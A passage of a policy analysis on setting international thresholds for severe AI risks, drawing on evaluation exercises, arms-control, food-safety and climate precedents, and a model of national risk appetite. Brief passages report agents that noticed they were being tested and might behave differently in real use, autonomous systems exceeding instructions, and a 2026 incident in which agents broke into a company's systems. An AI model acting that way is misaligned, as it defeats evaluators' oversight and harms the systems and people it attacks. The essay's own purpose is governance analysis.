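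Agents were harder to mark because annotators had to assess a whole series of actions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one AI judge disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The human annotators judged that the better of the two agents behaved safely in about 46% of tasks. If an AI judge disagreed with them on 25% of tasks and was always the more lenient, it would put that figure at 71%. Whether the agent met a 60% threshold would then depend on whether humans or the AI judge marked it.

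People also disagreed with each other. Annotators were unsure, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Canada's institute, which marked the Cantonese answers in the multilingual exercise, found that one test of copyright violations made no sense under Canadian law because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Better measurement will not remove these differences, so governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as harmful.

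Test settings also mattered, but much less than the choice of benchmark. In the cyber exercise, changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and more randomness made one model worse but left the other almost unchanged. Both models did much worse on the professional-level exercises than on the easier set. Two countries that test "cyber capability" with different benchmarks will therefore probably disagree more than two that use the same benchmark with different settings.

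The number of attempts also matters, as it would in a test for self-replication. On the easier set, the two models solved 39 and 45 of the 79 tasks in only some of their ten attempts, so about half the results depend on whether one success is enough to count a task as solved.

These exercises are still a long way from a test for severe risks. None covered biological or chemical weapons. The fraud and data-leak results came from a single run, and with only 156 tasks per language, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in real use.

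### What a group could have ready by June

The working group for the New Delhi summit was already discussing its two products two months before the summit adopted them. On a similar schedule, a group for Geneva would need drafts by about April 2027. The table lists products from easiest to hardest.

| Product | Who could prepare it | Evidence needed | Realistic by June 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Safety institutes and the OECD | Published frameworks and laws | Yes |
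| Threat scenarios | Governments with biosecurity and cyber specialists | Intelligence, past attacks, expert judgement | In outline |
| Reference tests | The institutes' network | Repeated runs by several testers | One cyber pilot |
| Table matching existing thresholds | Developers, with the institutes checking | Results from the same tests on each developer's models | Wording only |
| Notification triggers | Diplomats advised by incident investigators | Records of real incidents | A draft for willing states |
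| Options for levels | A mandated working group | All of the above | For one hazard at most |

**Definitions** need no new experiments. A group could define uplift as the success rate of people using a model without its safeguards, minus the success rate of similar people using only the tools available in a fixed year. That would settle whether to test with safeguards, which the Seoul ministers left unclear, and which baseline to use, which varies between companies. Subtracting also fits the advice of Koessler and colleagues to measure added risk in absolute terms. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% are both threefold, but the first adds 2 successes per 100 attempts and the second adds 40.

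**Threat scenarios** describe an attacker, their resources, the steps they must complete and the points where a model could help. Without them, it is hard to tell from a test score how dangerous a model is. Governments know the most about real attackers but will not publish what they know, and a detailed scenario could help someone carry out the attack. The group could probably agree on public outlines of two or three scenarios, such as a small team with basic training trying to produce a known pathogen, and leave the details to each government.

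**Reference tests** would have fixed tasks, settings and marking rules, and several institutes would run them on the same model. The group should report the spread between testers as well as the average. If three institutes measure success rates of 42%, 50% and 58%, reporting only the 50% average would hide that one of them found the model above a threshold of 55%. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed if any competent tester finds it crossed. The three earlier exercises came out within eight months, so a small cyber exercise starting in January could be finished in time. Biology would take longer, because studies with human volunteers are slow and fewer laboratories can run them.

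**Matching existing thresholds** would require testing models as well as comparing the companies' wording. The wording alone does not show whether OpenAI's High threshold for biology is stricter than Anthropic's CB-1. Each developer would have to run the reference tests and say what result would put a model over its own threshold. Each entry would also need a date, because Anthropic alone revised or clarified its thresholds at least twice in 2026.

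**Notification triggers** would specify which events a government must report, to whom and how fast. They may not need numerical thresholds. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, adopted five months after Chernobyl, requires states to report a release that could matter for another state's radiological safety. A comparable rule for AI could cover any agent that breaks into systems in another country without a human order. Supporters of the September statement could adopt it among themselves. Washington and Beijing have their own channel and would probably prefer to define its triggers bilaterally.

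**Options for levels** are the hardest because each one implies a judgement about acceptable risk, but the group could show ministers what each choice would mean. For biology, it might offer three levels: a model noticeably speeds up a trained biologist, enables a novice to make a known threat, or replaces scarce experts. Anthropic has already placed Claude Opus 5.5 at roughly the middle level, so choosing that level would probably mean setting conditions for models already in use, while choosing the highest would mean preparing for future ones.

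### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Experts from the two leading AI powers have already drafted some scenarios and red lines for military AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington, two participants published proposals (*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Reuters in The Straits Times).

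Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and health care, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

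Neither of these red lines would put nuclear command systems off limits, since a human could still order an attack on them. The lines are meant to prevent a war that nobody chose. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack would have minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack. A defensive AI might also respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side could mistake that response for an attack.

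Jiang therefore proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, on which a government could say an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and she thinks nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Her objection is serious because a decision may be due in minutes. Experts could reduce the problem by drafting a few standard messages for duty officers to send without political approval, but only the two governments could authorise this.

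Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen two months later addresses similar issues but, as far as is publicly known, lacks the definition Jiang wanted. Geneva is not the obvious place to supply it, because earlier summits left military uses aside and a group that tried to cover nuclear command as well as pathogens would need different experts and security clearances.

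### Preparing for the nuclear test ban

The most encouraging precedent for a technical group comes from Geneva. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference there set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. Such data can reveal underground nuclear tests, because explosions and earthquakes produce different patterns of waves. Governments appointed the scientists but did not let them judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban. The restriction kept that political dispute out of the group, and Western and Soviet-bloc scientists could work together.

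The group tested its designs on a large scale, and each test exposed practical problems that design work alone would have missed. In 1984, stations in more than 30 countries exchanged basic measurements over the links that weather services used. In 1991, they exchanged full recordings, which four experimental data centres processed. In a third test, begun in 1995, stations sent data to a single prototype centre near Washington.

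Negotiations on a comprehensive ban finally opened in 1994, and the treaty was ready for signature in September 1996. Its drafters could include a network of 170 seismic stations because scientists had spent years testing the idea. They also kept measurement separate from judgement, so the international data centre reports events and governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

A working group on AI could copy this separation and the use of national centres, so that each country runs the reference tests in its own facility and shares only the results. This might suit China and the United States, because neither is likely to let the other examine its best models.

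The comparison fails in other ways. Seismic waves cross borders, so a country can detect a rival's nuclear test from its own territory, but a dangerous model on a private server gives off no such signal. Seismologists could also calibrate their instruments on thousands of natural earthquakes a year, while severe AI incidents are still rare. Finally, the scientists had twenty years, but at the pace of progress that the UN panel reported, an AI test designed in 2027 would be obsolete long before a similar process ended.

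The treaty has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. So good technical work can be useful without full political agreement, but it cannot produce that agreement.

### How food safety separates risk from limits

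Food regulators have a more permanent division of labour. The United Nations agencies for food and health run the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). Its members serve as individual scientists and estimate how much of a substance people can safely consume. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which has more than 180 member governments, then decides on limits for food. A country may set a stricter limit, but world trade rules may require it to justify that limit scientifically.

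The dispute over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner, shows how this works. JECFA relied on a small study of volunteers, in which 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect on the heart. It divided this dose by 50 to allow for differences between people and for the small number of volunteers, and rounded the result, 1.3, down to an acceptable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram. For a 60-kilogram person, that is 60 micrograms a day.

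Governments then argued for years about the limits for meat. The European Union considered the evidence too weak. China pointed out that its people eat more pig offal, where residues are higher, so the same limit would expose them to more of the drug. In 2012 the Codex Commission adopted limits by 69 votes to 67, and the EU kept its ban.

The most useful lesson for AI is that ministers can disagree about a limit while using the same risk assessment. China's argument also has a close parallel in AI, where a model with the same measured uplift is more dangerous in a country with weak public health services. But the scientists' part also involved value judgements, since dividing by 50 instead of 100 was partly a choice about how cautious to be. An AI working group would make similar choices about safety margins, and it should list them separately so that ministers can change them.

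The food system also had advantages that AI regulators lack. A drug is always the same substance, and toxicologists can measure how its effect changes with the dose. A model's abilities change with new tools and better prompts, and its risk depends on people trying to get round its safeguards. A country that rejects the international limit for ractopamine can keep the meat out at its border, but it has no such protection against a pathogen that someone made with a model in another country. A system that lets each government set its own limits would therefore protect people much less well from severe AI risks than it does from risks in food.

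### Membership, secrecy and company influence

A group small enough to write a good draft will leave out most of the countries that have to accept it. China was not a member of the institutes' network, and the United States did not take part in the network's third exercise. Roles within the network are also very unequal. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the agent exercise, but no published record shows it running a model. No published record shows Canada running one either, so national wealth cannot fully explain the unequal roles.

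Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would slow an exercise down, but a government has more reason to trust a result that its own experts have reproduced. A reasonable compromise would be a drafting team of about a dozen people, with a wider group of countries that can repeat the tests and publish objections. Civil society would expect a place in that wider group, because Switzerland's communications minister, Albert Rösti, has called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

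The group would need to keep some of its tests secret. Publishing a biological test could instruct attackers, and publishing any test lets developers train their models on the answers. Even in the far less sensitive multilingual and agent exercises, the institutes did not reveal which model got which score. The group could publish its methods, harmless sample tasks and the spread of results, while a few institutes hold the real questions. Countries without access would still have to trust those institutes, but could reduce that dependence by choosing some of the testers themselves, including at least one from outside the countries that develop frontier models.

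Companies would have to take part, because they know their models best and control access to many of them. Contributors to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's consultation wanted industry as a "design partner". But companies may favour definitions that their current models already satisfy. The food system has the same weakness, since manufacturers supply much of the data that JECFA reviews. A group can limit the problem by having companies submit evidence and comment in public, but not write the options for levels. It should also require independent experts to declare payments from developers. The summit's organisers will not allow sponsors to exert undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, but a public list of who paid what would be more convincing.

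### When a working group replaces a decision

Governments that do not want to act can always ask for more study. The seismic experts kept meeting through most of the 1980s while no one was negotiating a comprehensive ban, and their work let governments point to some activity. Many people who want red lines fear the same outcome for AI, and the failure to follow up the Seoul promise gives them good reason.

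The lack of a draft was an obstacle in Paris, and the seismic experts' long preparation proved useful as soon as politics changed. These are reasons to do technical work only if somebody eventually has to decide. The mandate should therefore specify what ministers must decide as well as what the group must produce. It could require ministers, by the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, to choose one of the group's options, reject them all or publish their reasons for waiting. The public register that participants proposed in May would show who had done so. Ministers could also adopt the definitions and notification triggers in June 2027, without waiting for agreement on levels.

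The group can begin without the whole summit's permission. India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the past, present and future hosts, all signed the Seoul statement. On that basis, they could appoint a drafting team in January and invite China and the United States to send experts without asking either to endorse the result in advance.

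## Agreeing on a level when countries accept different risks

Even if a drafting team succeeded and every government accepted its measurements by June 2027, governments could still disagree about which models to allow. They could agree on how large a risk is but differ in risk appetite, meaning how much risk they will take in return for an expected benefit. Countries differ in what they stand to gain from AI and in what they could lose.

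### An illustrative example

If each government accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe up to the point where its expected yearly loss equals its yearly benefit, the highest chance it accepts is that benefit divided by the loss a catastrophe would cause. The figures below are invented.

| | Yearly benefit | Loss in a catastrophe | Highest accepted chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $200 billion | $10 trillion | 2% |
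| Country B | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| Whole world, including A and B | $300 billion | $50 trillion | 0.6% |

Country A accepts ten times as much risk as Country B, although both have the same facts and follow the same rule. Country A also accepts more risk than the world as a whole would, because it receives two-thirds of the benefits and would bear only a fifth of the loss.

Suppose experts agree that AI of a certain capability carries a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Country A gains $200 billion a year from the AI and would lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe, so its expected loss is $100 billion a year and it goes ahead. Country B gains $2 billion a year and has an expected loss of $10 billion. The world as a whole gains $300 billion a year and has an expected loss of $500 billion. A's decision is reasonable for A, but it leaves the world worse off by an expected $200 billion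 a year. A more accurate test would not change that.

Competition raises A's limit further. If a rival will deploy a similar system anyway, A's restraint might remove only half of the risk. Giving up $200 billion would then be worthwhile only if the total risk is above 4%, so A accepts 4% instead of 2%, even though its values and the danger haven't changed. If its restraint removed only a tenth of the risk, A would accept 20%.

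This can leave both rivals worse off. Suppose the rival has the same benefit and loss as A, and each country's system adds 1.5 percentage points of risk. A's net result, in billions of dollars a year, depends on what both do:

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −150 |
| A deploys | +50 | −100 |

Country A does better by deploying whether or not its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore deploy and lose $100 billion a year each, when they would have lost nothing if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would help both countries, but only if each could check that the other was keeping it.

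People disagree about whether the real rivals are in this position. In the US Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin dismisses the belief that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. NIPP, a US think tank on defence policy, argues that China is behind in foundation models and computing hardware, and would gain by speeding up while others slowed. In the example, A accepts 2% if Graylin is right about its rival and 4% if NIPP is. A disagreement about China's intentions can therefore matter as much as doubling the danger.

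The example leaves out a lot, including risk aversion. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. If A's government counted each dollar lost in a catastrophe as three, its limit would fall from 2% to about 0.7%.

Countries also can't undo some losses, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control, whereas a country that delays a system for a year loses that year's benefit and can change its mind. Even a small yearly risk adds up. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 64%, and at 0.2% it is about 10%. A catastrophe in the first year would also destroy the benefits of every later year, so estimates of the loss should include those benefits.

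Dollars also measure some of these losses badly, because people's lives are not worth less when their country's economy is small. The example also treats a country as one person, but the people who profit from AI may not be the ones who would suffer most from a disaster.

### What surveys show about attitudes to AI

Public attitudes toward AI differ widely between countries. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across these countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% in South Korea. The survey did not include China.

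In 2024, the polling company Ipsos surveyed more than 23,000 people online in 32 countries, including China. In China, 83% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The survey probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because online samples in China tend to be more urban and educated than the population.

Neither survey included a question about what chance of catastrophe people would accept, so neither measures risk appetite in the example's sense. People may be concerned about AI for reasons other than catastrophe. At a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants identified job losses as a primary worry among Western publics. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026.

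Pew's survey suggests that public opinion doesn't determine a government's position. Americans were among the most worried respondents, but their government is among the least willing to accept international limits. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China, so a risk level chosen by the United States and China alone would start with little public trust elsewhere.

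### What governments say they want

The United States rejects international control of AI but not every limit on it. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that his country "totally" rejected global governance and objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control". But he also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity", as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes, and said the administration was working with Congress on a national framework.

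President Trump has taken a similar position. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that he compared warnings about AI to earlier warnings about global warming. In the same speech, he said the United States would watch AI through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). After meeting President Xi in November, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd quotes him.

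The last remark is close to country A's reasoning, since it weighs a limit against the benefit that would be lost. It also fits the talks with Beijing, in which Washington could agree to something without giving an international body authority over American companies. But it is hard to tell how much danger Trump sees. In September he had called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A government that considers the risk close to zero could sign almost any limit and then insist that no model comes near it. Countries that seem to differ in how much risk they will accept may partly disagree about the facts.

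China supports international governance through the UN but has rejected calls for a slowdown. When American AI executives called for one in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The next day he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and described the UN as the "main channel" for governing it (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to curb China's AI development.

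These positions are consistent if Beijing sees a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead. They don't show what level of risk it would accept. Chatham House also thinks China could not accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Beijing might therefore agree to a limit in principle but refuse the checks a rival would need to believe China was keeping to the limit.

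The EU already has binding rules on AI. At the UN dialogue in July, its representative, Roberto Viola, wanted governance to start from trustworthy evidence gathered by independent scientists and warned countries against competing to have the weakest rules, according to Tanner and colleagues. Yet the EU had just postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, by 16 months. Chatham House attributes Europe's shift towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. The delay doesn't affect the separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but it shows that the risk a government accepts can change within a few years, and any agreed level would have to survive such changes.

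Many developing countries put access to AI first. According to Chatham House, they mostly lack frontier AI of their own and depend on the United States or China for technology, so they prioritize infrastructure, training data and computing power. In the six-month consultation before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

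This ranking is useful evidence about priorities, but Tanner and colleagues do not separate rich governments from poor ones, and a government that ranks capacity-building first may still want strict limits on dangerous models. Developing countries also disagree among themselves. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies at the General Assembly, and the leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed September's Call for Control.

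In this example, Country B accepts only a 0.2% risk because it gains so little from AI. If better access raised its yearly benefit from $2 billion to $20 billion, it would accept 2%, the same as A. Sharing the benefits would bring the two countries closer together by making B more tolerant of risk, without making A more cautious.

### Ways round the difference

Governments could agree on a minimum safety standard for every country and leave each free to be stricter. This suits harms that stay within a country, but B's stricter rule can't stop a pathogen that comes from A. At A's limit of 2%, B expects to lose $20 billion a year, ten times its benefit from the technology. If B banned the technology at home, it would still face that expected loss and would give up the benefit too.

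A floor at A's own limit can be useful if A has a rival. Without a rival, A would not go beyond that limit anyway, but two countries that race each accept up to 4% in the example. If both agreed to keep the total risk below 2%, neither would be worse off than if both had held back, and everybody else would face half as much danger. Even a floor that cautious countries consider far too weak could therefore be worth having, provided that it binds both rivals.

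A less ambitious option is to agree only on measurement. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the United States and China would both benefit from sharing tests and safeguards, because the next advance in testing might well come from China. China has shown some interest. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released on 14 September, supports cooperation on evaluation methods, according to *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, an opinion article by the policy researcher Bharath Reddy in The Indian Express. In July, a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capacity.

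Countries can agree on measurement relatively easily because it doesn't oblige anyone to stop, but for the same reason it reduces the risk only indirectly. If a shared test put the danger at 1%, country A would still go ahead. But it could no longer claim there was no danger, and the countries that bear most of the loss would have a stronger case for compensation or safeguards. NIPP objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, so it can't easily be counted and capped as weapons are in arms control. This objection applies more to a general cap on AI than to a shared test for one hazard.

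Countries can also agree to notify each other of incidents without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. Reddy considers incident reports and crisis communication the most feasible form of cooperation between the United States and China, and the two governments agreed on a channel in September. A warning doesn't prevent the first failure, but it may reduce the damage. If early warning cut B's loss in a catastrophe by a fifth, its expected loss at a 1% risk would fall from $10 billion to $8 billion a year, which is still four times B's benefit.

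The most promising option is probably to start with the few hazards that every state fears. No government gains much from letting an anonymous user get help with a pathogen. Suppose preventing this would cost A only $1 billion a year and B $10 million. By the rule in the example, A would then tolerate a yearly risk of 0.01% and B 0.001%. These limits still differ by a factor of ten, but both are so low that the same strict safeguard might meet them.

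The US government has already shown interest in this approach. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Reddy suggests one version in which users would have to prove their identity and accept monitoring once a model crossed a threshold for cyber capabilities. Governments and legitimate security researchers would keep their access, so neither country would have to give up the capability.

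The rule would conflict with the release of capable open-weight models, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, which would reduce this conflict but also take away some of what developing countries want. Tanner and colleagues' participants thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity through open models than through diplomatic commitments. The rule would also look like another means of keeping the technology in rich countries unless users such as a research hospital in Nairobi had a quick and fair way to prove that they should have access.

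Governments could also offer benefits to countries that join. In the example with a 1% risk, A gains $100 billion a year by deploying, and the rest of the world loses $300 billion. If A held back in return for a payment between those two figures, both sides would be better off. Poorer countries are unlikely to pay the leading AI power not to build something, but they could offer access to their markets, or refuse it to developers that exceed the limit.

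Countries like B would instead be offered access to models, computing power and training in return for adopting common safeguards. This could be a strong incentive. Many members of Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance about their access to American models after Washington restricted it in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. But a country that changes its laws in return for access needs to trust that its supplier won't cut it off a month later.

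The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined several of these incentives. Developing countries had about ten extra years to comply and later received money from a special fund. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every UN member state eventually joined. But industry could replace most of the chemicals at a reasonable cost, whereas a country that gave up a frontier model would have no equally good substitute.

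### What the climate talks' temperature goal did not bind

The best-known numerical limit governments have agreed on for a global danger is the one on warming. At the UN climate talks in Cancún in 2010, they set a goal of keeping the rise in global temperature since pre-industrial times below 2°C. They also decided to review whether this was strict enough and to consider 1.5°C, which small island states had pressed for because rising seas threaten their existence. Like A and B, countries disagreed about the level partly because they had different amounts to lose.

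The review included a Structured Expert Dialogue from June 2013 to February 2015. Scientists answered government negotiators' questions face to face, drawing largely on the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The final report described the 2°C limit as a "defence line" that governments should defend stringently, rejecting the idea that warming up to that level was safe, and said that less warming would be preferable. The evidence on 1.5°C was weaker, but the report advised pushing the line as low as possible.

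In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments aimed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments chose these figures themselves, but experts had made it difficult to describe 2°C as harmless, which strengthened the case of the countries that wanted a lower limit.

The agreed temperature did not determine how much any country could emit. Each government has to submit a plan and update it every five years, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty under the agreement to achieve it. In the decision that accompanied the agreement, governments noted that their plans would lead to emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, although the 2°C goal required about 40 billion. The United States has since left the agreement twice. In 2024, the average temperature for a calendar year exceeded 1.5°C for the first time, but the goal refers to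 an average over a longer period.

A similar number for AI would have even less effect by itself because, unlike the world's temperature, the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe can't be measured. If ministers in Geneva agreed on 0.6%, each government could approve its own companies' models and claim that the total was still below the limit. The ministers would also have to decide how to divide the 0.6% among countries and developers, the equivalent of the question that climate negotiators left to each government.

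The expert dialogue used in the climate talks is easier to copy than the temperature limit. A working group could question developers, evaluators and biosecurity specialists in front of negotiators, then publish what each risk level would mean for different countries. The climate dialogue took less than two years, so a version limited to one hazard could begin in Geneva and finish before the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates.

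### Would only a crisis bring agreement?

Chatham House doubts that better summits can overcome these differences. It expects governments and companies to act together only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore, and thinks a crisis could briefly create an opportunity to do so. It doesn't claim that a crisis is desirable. The outcome would depend on whether leaders presented the event as a shared threat, somebody had the authority to act, suitable institutions already existed, and the main powers had similar interests.

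Its strongest example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, economists understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place. The reforms that followed included a scoring system for the world's most important banks. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. After a shock, therefore, governments can agree on a threshold that has consequences. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules, and could expect the same after an AI crisis if they had not helped prepare for it.

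Smaller shocks have led to less change. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The UK reorganised how it responds to cyberattacks, but international governance changed little because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

A crisis can convince governments to act without bringing them closer on how much risk to accept. COVID-19 is the strongest example. It killed more than 7 million people by official counts and threatened every country, yet governments responded very differently. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, while China imposed strict limits on movement to keep infections near zero. Both governments knew the virus was dangerous, but they weighed deaths, freedom and economic damage differently.

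The AI incidents of 2026 resemble WannaCry more than the financial crisis. In July, agents broke into a company's systems, but the public didn't suffer large losses, and the damage didn't fall on all the major powers. It was also unclear how much ordinary security mistakes could explain. Within about ten weeks, political leaders called for common standards, and Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for incidents, but no binding international limit followed.

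Trump also went from calling the danger a hoax in September to supporting moderate regulation in November. The incidents and his two meetings with Xi may both have contributed, and no public evidence shows which mattered more. The events of 2026 show at most that incidents without mass casualties can move governments towards less demanding forms of cooperation. They don't prove that a larger disaster would bring agreement on a level. If an AI agent shut down a country's power grid, the government might blame a rival and respond by building more AI weapons.

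Waiting for a crisis also assumes that the first one will be survivable. That assumption is reasonable for a banking failure or a limited cyberattack, but much less so for an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control.

Chatham House wants treaty texts drafted in advance so that governments can use them quickly in a crisis, but it would leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments are ready to bring a treaty into force. That would make a text easier to draft, but governments would then have only a few weeks, under the pressure of a crisis, to settle the questions on which countries with different risk appetites disagree most. If the draft already included a working group's options for acceptable risk levels, governments would at least know what the choices were.
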